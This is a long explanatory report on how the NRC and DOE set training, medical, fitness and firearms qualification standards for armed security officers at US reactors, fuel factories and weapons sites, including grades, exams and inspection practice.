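# Training and Weapons Qualification Standards for Armed Nuclear Security Officers

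## Who guards US nuclear sites and which rules they train under

Armed nuclear security officers protect reactors, nuclear fuel factories and weapons sites in the United States against sabotage and theft. Most of them work for private companies, but the federal government decides what they must know, how well they must shoot and how often they must requalify. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian nuclear facilities and sets the training rules for their guards. The Department of Energy (DOE) is responsible for the plants and laboratories where the country builds and studies nuclear weapons, and it sets separate rules for the contractors who guard those sites.

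### Sites and employers

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, counts nearly 9,000 armed officers at US power reactors. *Wackenhut and Nuclear Power Plant* (2005), a post on the institute's blog, NEI Nuclear Notes, put the figure at 8,000. Plants had by then enlarged their forces by 60 percent to meet the NRC's security requirements, which implies an earlier total of about 5,000. The 8,000 and 9,000 figures come from industry publicity and are best treated as approximate. The licensee, the company that holds the NRC licence, may employ guards directly or hire a security firm, but is responsible for them in either case.

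Two privately run factories, BWX Technologies in Lynchburg, Virginia, and Nuclear Fuel Services in Erwin, Tennessee, are Category I facilities, which hold enough weapons-usable material to need the strictest protection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, defines that material as plutonium, uranium-233, or uranium enriched to 20 percent or more in uranium-235. The NRC licenses both factories, so their guards train under NRC rules, although the material they guard is more like what a weapons plant holds than what a power station holds.

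Contractors also employ the guards at Department of Energy (DOE) sites. A DOE protective force consists of unarmed security officers, armed security police officers (SPOs) and special response teams, whose main task is to retake a site or material that attackers have seized. For example, armed SPOs protect weapons-grade material in Building 3019 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, according to DOE's *FY 2026 Safeguards and Security Budget Request*. DOE's orders set what each site must achieve but not how, so contractors run their forces differently from site to site, according to the record of a U.S. Senate hearing in the 111th Congress (2009–2010). Growing physical demands on guards under an outdated personnel system helped cause a 44-day strike in 2007 at Pantex, the weapons assembly plant in Texas, according to the same record. Meeting training standards is also a condition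 of employment, and guards who fail can lose their posts.

### The design basis threat and the protective strategy

Because no guard force can prepare for every conceivable attack, the government defines the attackers a site must be able to defeat. This official description, called the design basis threat, covers their characteristics, equipment, methods and tactics. The NRC applies two versions to its licensees. Power reactors and Category I facilities must both protect against radiological sabotage, an attack intended to release radiation. Category I facilities must also protect against theft or diversion of their material.

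A site uses that description to work out its protective strategy, the plan for where armed officers go and what they do in an attack. At a reactor, planners begin by identifying target sets, the smallest combinations of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably lead to significant core damage or drain the cooling water from the spent fuel pool. Defenders can lose some equipment as long as attackers never complete a whole target set. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 5.75, which advises reactor licensees on training, divides the job into detecting, assessing, interdicting (blocking) and neutralising (stopping) any threat up to the design basis threat.

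Particular people at particular posts carry out each of those steps, and training standards are based on what they have to do. If the government adds a weapon to the official threat, planners may have to move a post or create one. The officer who takes the post then has a new task, which somebody has to teach and test. DOE has formalised this reasoning in its mission essential task list, an inventory of the tasks that guard assignments require. A site derives its list from its protection plan, which is designed to counter the adversary capabilities that DOE has defined.

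When the Department of Energy (DOE, 2013) rewrote its guard standards, it explained that its sites had changed their defensive strategy since the 1980s and 1990s. Attackers would now have to break through a "pre-positioned, layered defense" of hardened positions, armoured vehicles and barriers. Skill with sophisticated weapons and detection systems therefore mattered more, as did keeping the mature officers who had it. DOE adjusted its firearms, medical and fitness rules to suit. It also wanted the changes to cut training costs, reduce injuries from fitness tests and comply with disability law.

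The threat that guards must prepare for is open to debate. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC raised the number of attackers that plants had to be ready for, according to a critic of the agency in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001*. Industry has since asked for revisions too. The Nuclear Energy Institute sent the NRC recommendations in October 2025, and NRC staff held a closed meeting with the institute the following February to clarify them, according to Simonian (2026), in *Summary of February 05, 2026, Closed Meeting with the Nuclear Energy Institute*. Any change the NRC made in response could alter what guards have to practise, even if the training rules stayed the same.

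### The two rulebooks

Both sets of standards are in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which covers energy. The NRC's are in Part 73, Appendix B. Power reactors follow only Section VI. All other licensees covered by the appendix, including the Category I factories, follow only Sections I to V, according to the text as of January 2025 on FindLaw, a legal reference site. Those five sections cover suitability for employment, training and qualification, weapons training, weapons qualification, and equipment.

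Under either version, the licensee submits a training and qualification plan to the NRC showing how it will meet the criteria. Once the NRC approves the plan, the licensee must follow it, and inspectors can enforce both the plan and the general rule. Contract guards must meet the same criteria as the licensee's employees. At Category I facilities, the plan may be part of the site's wider physical protection plan.

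DOE's rulebook is Part 1046 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Medical, Physical Readiness, Training, and Access Authorization Standards for Protective Force Personnel* (2013). It covers contractor guards, and applicants for their jobs, at sites the government owns or leases. DOE can choose to draw on it for federal guard forces. The government both hires the contractors and regulates their guards, and a designated federal official oversees the force at each site. Contractors have little room to negotiate. Exemptions must be approved by the Secretary of Energy, the Deputy Secretary or, at weapons sites, the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the semi-autonomous DOE agency that runs the weapons programme. No exemption can excuse an officer from an essential function of the job.

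The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules are the older of the two. In August 1978 the agency required licensees with reactors or large amounts of weapons-usable material to draw up training plans for their guards, and published Appendix B as the standard for judging those plans. Its *Standard Review Plan for Training and Qualifications Plans for Security Personnel*, a 2000 manual for staff who review Category I plans, describes this history. In 2000, Appendix B was still essentially the 1978 text. Its rifle test still refers to a National Rifle Association rule book that took effect in March 1976.

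Oddly, factories holding material for bombs therefore work from an older general text than power stations do. The NRC has made up the difference elsewhere in Part 73, so Sections I to V cover only part of what a Category I guard has to do. In November 1988 it required Category I facilities to form tactical response teams, test their guards' shooting at night and hold mock attacks. Its stated aim was to keep the factories comparable to similar DOE sites. It added new daytime shooting courses in 1993 and an annual physical performance test in 1994.

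Reactors got separate training rules as a result of September 11. The NRC first acted by order, which is faster than making a rule. On April 29, 2003, it issued two orders, one revising the design basis threat and the other setting new training and qualification requirements for security personnel. Plants rewrote their plans, and the agency finished approving them in October 2004. In March 2009, it turned the substance of its orders into a permanent rule, which added Section VI and was the first significant revision of its reactor security requirements in nearly 30 years (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2009).

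The 2009 rule also went beyond the orders, drawing on what the NRC had learned from inspections and mock attacks. It raised minimum scores on the tests in the training plans, set a minimum age of 18 and physical requirements for unarmed officers, and added qualification standards for supporting staff such as weapons instructors, armourers and drill controllers. Plants had until March 31, 2010 to comply. The NRC did not require them to submit their revised training plans for approval, reasoning that most of the requirements closely resembled the orders and that it had reviewed every plan in 2004. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes a further overhaul of Part 73, including its training requirements.

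DOE published its original Part 1046 in 1984. It proposed a rewrite in March 2012, issued it in September 2013 and put it into effect in March 2014. The rewrite replaced the job titles of guard and security inspector with security officer and security police officer, and introduced the task-list method, which DOE adapted from the military. Amendments in 2015 and 2023 kept that framework.

### Trained, qualified, authorised to be armed, ready

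People often use these four words interchangeably, which causes a good deal of confusion about guard standards. A trained officer has received instruction. A separate paragraph in Sections I to V of Appendix B requires anyone who needs training for a security task to receive it, according to the plan, before starting the task.

Qualification means that an officer has met the standard and that someone has recorded it. An officer who completes the training but fails the shooting test is not qualified. Under the NRC's rules for fuel facilities, a supervisor from the licensee's security organisation must attest to each person's qualifications, even if a contractor employs the guard. DOE defines qualification as a "documented determination" that a person meets the medical, physical and, where relevant, firearms standards for a particular position, and has the necessary knowledge, skills and access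 authorisations. An officer qualified for one post may therefore not be qualified for another. Both sets of rules rely on documents to establish qualification, so inaccurate records make it unreliable.

Authority to carry a weapon comes from the law, regardless of an officer's skill. DOE's armed officers have federal authority, chiefly under section 161(k) of the Atomic Energy Act, to carry firearms and to make arrests without a warrant for listed offences. Guards at licensed plants are private citizens in this respect. Appendix B's subjects for fuel-facility training include "the authority of private guards", their powers to detain people and the use of deadly force. Ordinary firearms law applies to these guards unless the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lifts it. In 2005 Congress added section 161A to the Act, which lets the NRC authorise certain licensees to use weapons as powerful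 as machine guns. The NRC implemented that section 18 years later in *Enhanced Weapons, Firearms Background Checks, and Security Event Notifications* (2023). Congress also required certain security staff to undergo fingerprint and FBI database background checks, and anyone who fails cannot take up a post that requires them.

Readiness is the loosest of the four terms. It concerns whether the officer and the surrounding force could do the job if an attack began now. Part 1046 uses the word for its physical standards, which include timed runs for officers in mobile roles, but these cover only part of the ordinary meaning. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspection practice comes closer. Under its 2025 procedure for reviewing security training, inspectors are to verify that the licensee has an approved plan and follows it, and to observe other parts of the protection programme for "continued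 operational readiness". The two checks can give different results, because an officer who qualified in spring may be exhausted, out of practice or unfamiliar with a new barrier by November, even with every certificate still in date.

DOE's list of job functions does not prevent a commander at the scene of a national security emergency from using any available member of the protective force, regardless of grade.

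### What the public can read

The general standards are public, including the medical limits, the minimum shooting scores, the intervals between tests and the definitions of each DOE grade. The details of the design basis threat are secret, as are the parts of a site's plans that would help an attacker. An outsider can therefore find the score an officer needs, but cannot judge from the rules alone whether officers with that score would defeat the attackers the government plans for.

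For NRC sites, the main category of protected information is Safeguards Information, sensitive security material that the law shields from disclosure even when it is not classified. It covers the details of the measures the NRC ordered after September 11. The agency disclosed that it issued a training order in 2003 and described the results in general terms, such as more training and extra patrols. At Category I facilities, Safeguards Information also covers the parts of a training plan that reveal features of the protection system or how guards would respond. The rest of the plan does not need this protection on those grounds.

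The NRC reported 162 security inspections in 2025, with 64 findings. It rated 57 of the findings "Green", its lowest level of significance. Two violations were serious enough for escalated enforcement. The details of all 64 findings are in a second, nonpublic volume of the report to Congress.

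## Being qualified at a licensed nuclear plant

An officer becomes qualified at a reactor by completing the steps in the licensee's training and qualification plan. Section VI of Appendix B, which FindLaw reproduces, sets the plan's minimum contents. Regulatory Guide 5.75, the NRC's *Training and Qualification of Security Personnel at Nuclear Power Reactor Facilities* (2009), describes one acceptable way to meet these requirements, but licensees may use another. This section follows one applicant for a job as an armed responder.

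### From application to first armed shift

The applicant must be at least 21 and must have a high school diploma or have passed an equivalent test of mathematics, language and reasoning. Section VI excludes only felons whose convictions reflect on their reliability. However, an armed officer must also be allowed to possess a gun under state and federal law, and federal law generally forbids guns to anyone with a felony conviction. The gun laws therefore bar most felons from armed posts, including those Section VI would accept. Licensees get this information from the background investigation they carry out before giving someone unescorted access to the plant.

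A health professional then examines the applicant, and a licensed physician makes the final decision. Distance vision, with or without glasses or contact lenses, must be at least 20/30 in the better eye and 20/40 in the other. A person with 20/40 vision reads at 20 feet what someone with normal sight reads at 40. Near vision must be at least 20/40 in the better eye, and the field of vision must be at least 70 degrees across. The applicant must distinguish red, green and yellow, although the licensee can evaluate someone with a mild colour defect on the job. Loss of vision in one eye disqualifies an applicant, as does glaucoma unless treatment controls it without side effects that interfere with the work.

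Hearing loss in the better ear may average no more than 30 decibels at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 hertz, with no reading above 40. A hearing aid is acceptable if the applicant meets this standard while wearing it. Section VI lists no other diseases, but an applicant with any condition that could interfere with the job must show that treatment controls it. An applicant with a history of alcoholism or drug addiction must have completed rehabilitation.

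To meet the psychological standard, an applicant must be evaluated by a licensed psychologist, a psychiatrist or a physician with relevant training, who must determine that the applicant has no emotional instability that would interfere with the job. Section VI does not prescribe a test, an interview method or a cut-off score, so two plants could assess the same person differently and both comply. The applicant must also pass a fitness test designed for the site, after a physician certifies that the applicant can safely attempt it.

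Training for the job itself begins with the guide's list of 28 "critical tasks", and a plan should include every one that applies at the site. Trainers analyse each job, pick out the difficult and important tasks, write measurable objectives and tests, teach the course and revise it based on the results. The nuclear industry calls this the systematic approach to training.

The guide assigns each element of a task one or more of four codes. One code requires the trainee to perform the task under supervision every year, with no substitute. The others call for performance with an alternative allowed, simulation under realistic conditions, or an oral examination. If an element has more than one code, the evaluator should use the first unless doing so would endanger people or disrupt the plant, and should record the reason for any change.

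An applicant who will have a role in defeating an attack must complete at least 40 hours of on-the-job training for such emergencies before being assigned to that role. The training covers 13 subjects, including use of force, movement under threat, defensive positions, communications, target sets and the protective strategy, which leaves an average of about three hours per subject. Officers do not have to repeat the 40 hours when they are promoted. Under the NRC's *Security Training* (2024), inspection procedure 71130.07, an armed officer who becomes a response team leader should receive extra hours, but the licensee decides how many. Hours alone are weak evidence of skill, so Section VI also requires trainees to demonstrate that they can apply what they have learned.

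The written exam has a pass mark of 80 percent and covers the applicant's duties and the signs that someone has tampered with safety or security equipment. Armed officers also take an annual exam. The guide recommends nine subjects for it, including deadly force, powers of arrest and the tactics attackers might use. The licensee writes the questions, and Section VI does not require a correct answer to any particular one. A candidate could therefore get every question on deadly force wrong and still pass, provided those questions carried no more than a fifth of the marks. Separate instruction on state deadly force law and the hands-on demonstrations of required tasks that every candidate must complete reduce that risk.

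After an applicant qualifies with each assigned weapon, a qualified training instructor must sign to document the qualification, and a security supervisor must sign to attest to it. The guide allows the instructor to rely on personal observation or on information from other trainers, field training officers or specialists. Since neither signer has to have watched the applicant qualify, the supervisor's signature adds little protection unless the supervisor checks the instructor's evidence.

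### No duty before qualification

Under Section VI, a licensee may not let anyone perform a security function, or return to one, until that person has met the requirements of the appendix and the plan. Only the Commission can authorise an exception. The licensee therefore has to fill armed posts with people who are already qualified, even when it is short of staff.

The rule applies to each duty separately. Even warehouse workers who search deliveries must qualify for that task, but they need only the training relevant to it. Mistakes are easy to make with officers returning from a long illness or a military deployment, and the NRC tells its inspectors to include them when sampling records. Officers who fail to requalify may not perform security duties until they pass.

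Category I fuel facilities work on the same principle, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's manual for reviewing their plans describes how a site can employ people who are not currently qualified for a post. A new employee typically works as an unarmed watchman while waiting for access authorisation or advanced training. A guard who temporarily loses a qualification can move to a less demanding post while regaining it. Without such arrangements, every failed test would take a person off the roster completely, and supervisors would have a stronger motive to pass doubtful candidates.

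### Training "as closely as practicable"

Section VI requires the training programme to simulate, "as closely as practicable", the specific conditions in which each individual will work. For example, an officer who would defend a raised position in a gas mask needs to practise shooting from a height while wearing one. The guide adds that officers should train with equipment equivalent to what the protective strategy requires, and that licensees should review training when site conditions change.

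Appendix B does not define "practicable". A licensee can reasonably limit realism to avoid injuring people or interfering with a running reactor, but it is less clear whether it can do so to save money. Elsewhere in Section VI, the mock attackers in exercises must replicate the official threat "as closely as possible", a stricter standard. The contrast suggests, but does not prove, that the NRC meant to give licensees some latitude over training conditions.

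The guide's task codes give the best indication of how far that latitude extends. They allow an evaluator to switch to a less realistic method for reasons of safety or plant operations, but they don't list cost as a reason. However, licensees don't have to follow the guide, so it can't establish what the rule means.

The phrase leaves wide latitude for night shooting, for example. The guide allows reactor officers to train in combat firing on indoor ranges or with tinted eyewear instead of shooting at night. Tinted glasses dim a target but do not reproduce the shadows and floodlights of a real perimeter. Guards at Category I facilities, by contrast, must fire their night qualification course at night, and the rules prohibit simulating darkness during the day.

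A clause this flexible is easiest to enforce once a licensee has turned it into a specific commitment. An inspector would struggle to prove that a site could practicably have done more, but if the approved plan commits the site to training on a full-size copy of a defensive position, the inspector can check whether the copy exists.

### The rules for fuel factories

Sections I to V of Appendix B cover the Category I factories. Unlike Section VI, they list 100 areas of knowledge, skill and ability that a licensee must consider when writing its plan. About a third concern shipments by road, rail, air or sea. The rest range from searching packages and writing reports to handling hostage situations and providing support fire.

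However, these sections set no minimum hours and no pass mark for a written exam, and they contain nothing like the "as closely as practicable" clause. A guard must demonstrate each skill to whatever standard the plan specifies. Reactor officers have fixed hours and pass marks but no required syllabus, although the reactor guide offers an optional list of 66 topics that closely follows the older list.

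The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) manual sorts the training topics relevant to a plant into 11 groups, starting with basic orientation and access control. All uniformed staff would study the first six groups, while the others are for armed guards or people with a specific security function. The licensee decides which topics each post requires and how deeply to teach them, so a site could include every required topic but teach some superficially unless an NRC reviewer objected. The manual also says that the regulations set no particular qualifications for trainers, but Section VI requires reactor firearms instructors to hold a certificate from a state or national body and renew it at least every three years.

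The older sections go further in a few respects. They require supervisors to keep watching guards for signs of emotional instability during ordinary work, and a trained professional to verify any concern. They also state that they do not authorise a licensee to judge a person's reading habits, politics or religion, which is a sensible limit on a screening process that otherwise depends heavily on judgement.

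Section 73.46 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), on physical protection at fixed sites, also requires a tactical response team. Its members may have other duties only if they can drop them and respond immediately. Each carries a 9mm semiautomatic pistol. All but one also carry a shotgun or semiautomatic rifle, and the other carries a rifle of at least .30 calibre. Members must complete training in response tactics on top of what other armed guards receive, and pass a harder running test.

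Appendix H to Part 73 contains the shooting courses for the team and the site's other guards. Under the accompanying rules, a guard may shoot for the record only once a day. Anyone who fails must give up armed duties and retrain before trying again, and anyone who fails twice in a row must then pass twice in a row. These rules make it harder for a poor shot to pass by luck after repeated attempts. Section VI sets no comparable limits on retakes for reactor officers.

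A drafting error has confused the relationship between the two appendices. As written, the regulation required fuel facility guards to qualify under Appendix H "in addition to" Appendix B, which contains shooting tests from the 1970s. According to the manual, the NRC intended to delete those words when it introduced new courses in 1993, and only the Appendix H tests apply. The eCFR, the government's online edition of the code, still requires guards to requalify under both Appendix B and the paragraph that invokes Appendix H. A reader without the manual would probably conclude that guards had to take both sets of tests.

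### Site-specific or uniform standards

Section VI is most exact about things that are easy to count, such as age, eyesight, hours, pass marks and dates. It leaves most of the job's content, including the exam questions, the fitness test and the tactical shooting course, to the licensee. Related rules in the eCFR require a reactor's security plans to describe the site-specific conditions that affect how the reactor meets NRC requirements.

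This makes sense because plants differ in layout, equipment, target sets and the posts their officers defend. An officer who knows general tactics but not the way to an assigned position is of little use in an attack. Uniform tests can also waste effort. For example, a Category I licensee may ask the NRC to waive the 50-yard handgun stage by showing that nobody could need to fire a handgun at that distance on its site.

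Detailed national rules also tend to go out of date. The equipment list in Section V still gives hand-fired flares as its example of a night vision aid. The shotgun course in Section IV still includes firing from the hip, although in 1988 the NRC let Category I guards shoot from the shoulder instead.

One argument for uniform standards is that licensees pay for the training they design, which gives them a reason to define training needs narrowly. Another is that plants are hard to compare when their tests differ, because an 80 percent score on an easy exam may represent less knowledge than 70 percent on a hard one.

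NRC approval is meant to prevent licensees from abusing their discretion, but it has gaps. The agency waived review of the reactor plans revised under the 2009 rule. It also lets Category I licensees change a plan without prior approval if the change does not reduce the plan's effectiveness. They must report the change within 60 days of making it, and the NRC then decides whether it agrees.

This old disagreement resurfaced in June 2026, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed overhauling Part 73. The NRC would replace "decades-old prescriptive requirements" with a performance-based framework, which specifies the result and leaves the method to the licensee. Its stated aims include supporting new reactor designs and reducing unnecessary burden. The package would also change drug and alcohol testing. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability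 to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), the rule would let owners dramatically weaken their defences to save money.

The proposal was apparently still pending in late October. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026), on the trade news site ISSSource, described a separate licensing rule as the first major change to reactor regulations the agency had finalised under the same executive order.

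Neither side is right about every part of the standard. Each plant has to set its own tasks because they depend on its protective strategy. But the eyesight an armed officer needs, the number of times a candidate may retake a test and the questions nobody should be allowed to miss vary much less from plant to plant, and leaving them to each plant gains little. Section VI already sets the eyesight requirement and could set the other two without prescribing how any site defends itself. Relaxing the written requirements further would make the NRC more dependent on how well its inspectors can test performance.

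### How the NRC checks

Inspectors review security training at each operating reactor every two years. They first compare the approved plan and the site's procedures with a sample of individual records. If the plan provides for all armed responders to carry gas masks, for instance, the inspector picks several responders and looks for proof that they trained and qualified with the masks. Inspectors also interview officers, preferably at their posts, and watch them work. If an activity is not taking place during the visit, they can ask the licensee to demonstrate it.

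The procedure divides inspection items into three tiers. The minimum inspection covers the 14 first-tier items and takes about 20 hours. Most of these items involve reading plans and records, but inspectors must also observe the tactical shooting course. The target is 25 items in about 27.5 hours, made up of the whole first tier, six of the ten items in the second and five from the third. The second tier includes a firearms demonstration by officers the inspector selects and a broad check of whether staff know their duties, but an inspection can meet its target without either. This ranking is odd because these two items are better evidence of what officers can do than any file.

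When inspectors call for the firearms demonstration, they should choose officers with a range of ability, including marginal shooters, which is a good safeguard against a licensee sending only its best people. The sample size is less clear. The procedure's general guidance refers to "at least 20 percent" of the shift, but its specific instruction is to take no more than 20 percent. Its worked example takes five officers from a shift of 23 to 27, which is more than 20 percent of a shift of 23 but less than 20 percent of a shift of 27. Inspectors also arrange the shooting with the licensee in advance, so officers may have time to practise.

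For a plant that is under construction or restarting after a permanent shutdown, the NRC's *Security Training* (2025) requires inspectors to complete every item instead of choosing among tiers. But they may have to rely on written procedures because some of the activities they would normally watch will not have started.

The inspectors' strongest power comes from Section VI, which requires anyone with a security duty to demonstrate the knowledge, skills and abilities for that duty when an authorised NRC representative asks. An inspector at a reactor can now test the officer on post directly. Under the earlier reactor rule, in the NRC text that a university library archived in May 2009, the licensee had to demonstrate the ability of its security personnel. Category I facilities still have a similar duty.

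## Graded roles and special response teams at Department of Energy sites

DOE defines the differences between armed posts in its regulation, while the NRC leaves each reactor licensee to work them out. Part 1046 of the Code of Federal Regulations sorts protective force members into five grades and lists the essential functions of each, meaning the duties that a person in that grade must be able to perform. Fitness and training requirements rise with the duties, so an officer who guards a doorway does not have to meet the standard for an officer who may have to retake a building.

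As of June 12, 2026, Part 1046 had last changed in June 2023. A separate DOE order, set out in *Protective Force Operations* (Hojnacke, 2021), governs how sites manage their forces. It covers federal and contractor guards and replaced DOE's earlier statement of tactical doctrine.

### The five grades

Security officers are the lowest grade. They carry no firearms and have no DOE authority to arrest or detain anyone. They check badges, escort visitors, patrol, search people and vehicles, assess alarms and give basic first aid. They must also be able to smell smoke and the tracer gases that reveal prohibited articles, defend themselves without a weapon, and work in places where no help may be available.

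A fixed-post security police officer (SPO) must be able to do all of this and also use weapons and basic tactics to stop armed attackers, judge what those attackers probably want and can do, and make life-or-death decisions for as long as an emergency lasts. The officer may have to work for long periods in protective clothing, in extreme heat or cold, or in noise and poor visibility. Some medical standards are also stricter for armed officers, who may use only one hearing aid to meet the hearing standard, while unarmed officers may use two. Sites may assign fixed-post officers only to posts with "no planned requirement for response away from that post".

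SPOs with mobile defensive duties respond to alarms on foot or by vehicle, boat or aircraft. They must be able to operate armoured vehicles, intercept attackers and go from rest to near-maximum effort without warming up. Posts that require extensive tactical movement on foot need an SPO of the next grade. Part 1046 adds only one function for that officer, supporting the pursuit and recovery of whatever attackers have taken, and mobile defensive officers already have a similar duty. In practice, the two grades therefore differ in how far the officer has to move on foot, and the higher grade has a longer timed run.

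Special response team (SRT) members must meet every requirement for extensive movement on foot and be able to work in an aggressive, mobile team. They use special weapons and tactical vehicles and handle incidents that other officers cannot. Their main job is recapture (taking back material still on the site) and recovery (getting it back after it has left). They also reinforce denial missions, in which defenders try to keep attackers from reaching the material.

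Newly hired SPOs must pass the most demanding physical standard in use at their site, whatever their post, so a recruit who will spend the first year at a gate may have to run as fast as an SRT member. The lower armed grades mostly help officers already in the force, who can move down with age or after an injury. Managers must tell the site's physician about any planned change of grade and, for a downward move, include relevant information, such as an apparent inability to perform an essential function.

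The National Training Center, DOE's security training school in Albuquerque, New Mexico, still uses older names for the armed grades, SPO-I, SPO-II and SPO-III, on its SRT page. An SPO-I defended fixed posts, an SPO-II fought on the move and an SPO-III also had special response skills. These grades do not exactly match the current ones. Before 2013, even an SPO-I had to pass the shorter run that now applies to mobile defensive officers. DOE created the fixed-post standard, which has no run, when it rewrote Part 1046 that year.

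### From a task list to a test

To turn essential functions into training, a contractor first identifies the tasks its mission depends on and reviews them every year. It uses these tasks to prepare a job analysis or a mission essential task list for each assignment. DOE has generic versions for common jobs, but a site must write its own for any other jobs, which may include dog handlers, investigators and pilots. The training programme must define a minimum level of competence for each task, teach to clear performance objectives and include tests where people perform the work. The federal official who oversees the force must approve the programme every year.

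In a hypothetical example, an SPO staffs a vehicle gate, and the site's plan never requires the officer to leave it. One task on the list is to stop an armed driver from forcing the gate. An analyst would break this task into smaller actions: recognising the threat, reporting it by radio while wearing a respirator, taking cover, deciding whether the law permits deadly force, firing if it does, and restraining anyone who surrenders.

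Those actions determine the curriculum. The officer needs classroom instruction in deadly force, radio practice in a respirator, firing practice behind the kind of barrier found at the gate, and practice with handcuffs. A sensible test would combine these skills, with an instructor playing the driver while the officer has to report, take cover and make the right decision within a time limit. In some runs the driver should be lost and unarmed, because an officer who shoots every time has not learned the task. The site would have to set the passing standard, since Part 1046 requires a well-defined minimum for each task but does not specify one.

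The annual maintenance course would cover the same tasks. The site could test the fixed-post physical standard all at once or record its elements separately during refresher training and firearms qualification, as long as the officer demonstrates all of them within the year. If planners later mounted a machine gun at the gate, they would have to add it to the task list, and the officer would have to demonstrate proficiency with it before staffing the post.

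This method depends on a complete list, because officers are not trained or tested on tasks the analyst leaves out. A record of officers' normal days would be a poor starting point, because it would omit skills they rarely use. Most SPOs, for example, get no practice at making arrests in their daily work. *Nuclear Security* (2010), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reported that guards at six major DOE sites had made no unassisted arrest under their federal authority for more than 25 years. The last were of nine trespassers at the Pantex weapons plant in 1981 and 1983. Part 1046 still requires every SPO to be able to arrest and restrain a suspect. This requirement is sensible, because officers who never make arrests can keep up the skill only by training and testing for it.

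Sites have also put equipment into service before the training was ready. In 2007, DOE's Inspector General reported that one site's course on a weapon central to its defence did not give officers the knowledge and skills to do their assigned tasks. According to GAO, a follow-up inspection in 2008 found similar problems at several other sites. Some sites had bought advanced weapons without including them in their response plans. Trainers cannot derive tasks for a weapon from a plan that omits it, so planning was at fault as well as teaching.

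### The basic course and the SRT course

Before starting work, a new SPO must complete the training for unarmed officers, DOE's approved basic SPO course, and further training specific to the site. Anyone who has worked as an SPO at a DOE facility may be able to skip the basic course if the site assesses them and agrees.

In 2008 the course was called Basic Security Police Officer Training. Sites tailored it to their needs, and it lasted 9 to 16 weeks. DOE was already preparing a more tactical replacement. A classified review in 2004 had concluded that DOE guards were better prepared for industrial security and keeping order than for fighting a paramilitary attacker. DOE responded with the Tactical Response Force programme, which was meant to teach guards to "move, shoot, and communicate" as a unit. Instructors described the new approach as "more military, less police", according to the National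 Training Center's *FocusOn NTC*.

The replacement, Tactical Response Force I, now appears to be the usual way into the job, at least at some sites. At Pantex, 19 new SPOs completed more than 300 hours of the course, or more than seven and a half 40-hour weeks, according to the plant's *Protective Force graduates*. The National Training Center scheduled three classes at its own site in 2026, each about six and a half weeks long. However, its *Proforce Training Department* catalogue also lists the older basic course.

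Sites can teach the new course themselves, and its length varies widely. In early 2024, a class at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee lasted about seven weeks, and one at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina lasted nearly 12. A class at Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington state, started in November 2023 and finished almost 17 weeks later. These figures are calendar time, and the Hanford class ran through the winter holidays, so a class that lasted twice as long did not necessarily include twice as much instruction.

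DOE limits such differences mainly through its National Training Center, which develops courses, certifies instructors and assesses each site's training plans. The center's mobile teams can teach at most DOE sites, and its gunsmiths certify the armourers who maintain the guards' weapons. It also offers a four-day course on job analysis, which the task-list method depends on. Most sites run their own training, though, so the center influences an ordinary class largely by certifying the instructor and assessing the training plan.

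An SPO must pass a DOE-approved SRT basic qualification course before joining an SRT. The National Training Center describes the team's work as interdiction, interruption and neutralisation of attackers, and containment, denial, recapture, recovery and pursuit. The centre's 2026 schedule includes Tactical Response Force II, a course of about four and a half weeks that Y-12 also hosted. The course's title and position in the sequence suggest that it is for SRT candidates, but the schedule does not list entry requirements.

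Hanford's SRT course is longer, running eight hours a day, five days a week, for six weeks, according to Wojtanik, who covered it for a regional business publication. That is 240 hours, five times the typical instruction for police SWAT teams in the state. The comparison is of limited use because it counts only course hours, not any experience the police officers already have.

After the basic qualification course, SRT members train for their own site. The Code of Federal Regulations requires this local programme to be based on the site's task list and to cover normal and emergency conditions. Local training matters more for an SRT than for most guards because a team can practise entering buildings anywhere but can learn the doors, vaults and hazards of a particular plutonium facility only there or on a good copy of it. An officer who transfers from another DOE site's SRT may therefore be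 excused the basic course, but Part 1046 makes no such exception for the local training.

DOE also employs federal agents to move weapons-grade material between its sites, and in 2008 they trained much more than most site guards. Their basic course lasted 21 weeks, and officials estimated that they spent about a third of their working time in training. Part of the difference arose because the agents drive heavy trucks on public roads and need commercial licences. Training also depended on funding, and GAO reported that the weapons sites received no dedicated money for Tactical Response Force training until fiscal year 2009, four years after the policy began.

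### Keeping a grade and losing it

Unarmed officers and security police officers (SPOs) must complete a maintenance course every year. Special response team (SRT) members must receive annual training in every area on their task list, in two or more sessions "appropriately spaced throughout the year". A site could legally give an ordinary SPO the whole year's maintenance training in one block. The stricter rule for SRTs makes sense because a team's skills depend on its members practising together, and its membership changes.

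An unarmed officer or SPO who falls below the minimum level of competence must complete remedial training designed around that person's weaknesses. If an SRT member falls below it, the contractor may choose remedial training or immediate removal from the team. An unarmed officer or SPO who fails at the end of remedial training loses that status. An SRT member who fails loses only the SRT qualification and can continue as an SPO if still qualified.

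Part 1046 is more lenient about weak knowledge than about poor shooting or fitness. If an officer needs remedial training in the same weapon, or in the physical standard, for three qualification periods in a row, the site cannot offer it a fourth time. The regulation sets no such limit for the maintenance courses, so an SPO could in principle fail the annual course every year, pass after remedial training and stay armed indefinitely. A contractor could set a stricter rule, and it would be reasonable to do so for tasks such as deciding when to use deadly force.

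### Uneven standards and shortened careers

In its January 2010 review, GAO examined how the grades worked in practice at the six sites that expected to keep weapons-grade material for the foreseeable future. Together, these sites had 2,339 unionised guards and 376 supervisors in September 2008. Each site had its own contract and union agreement.

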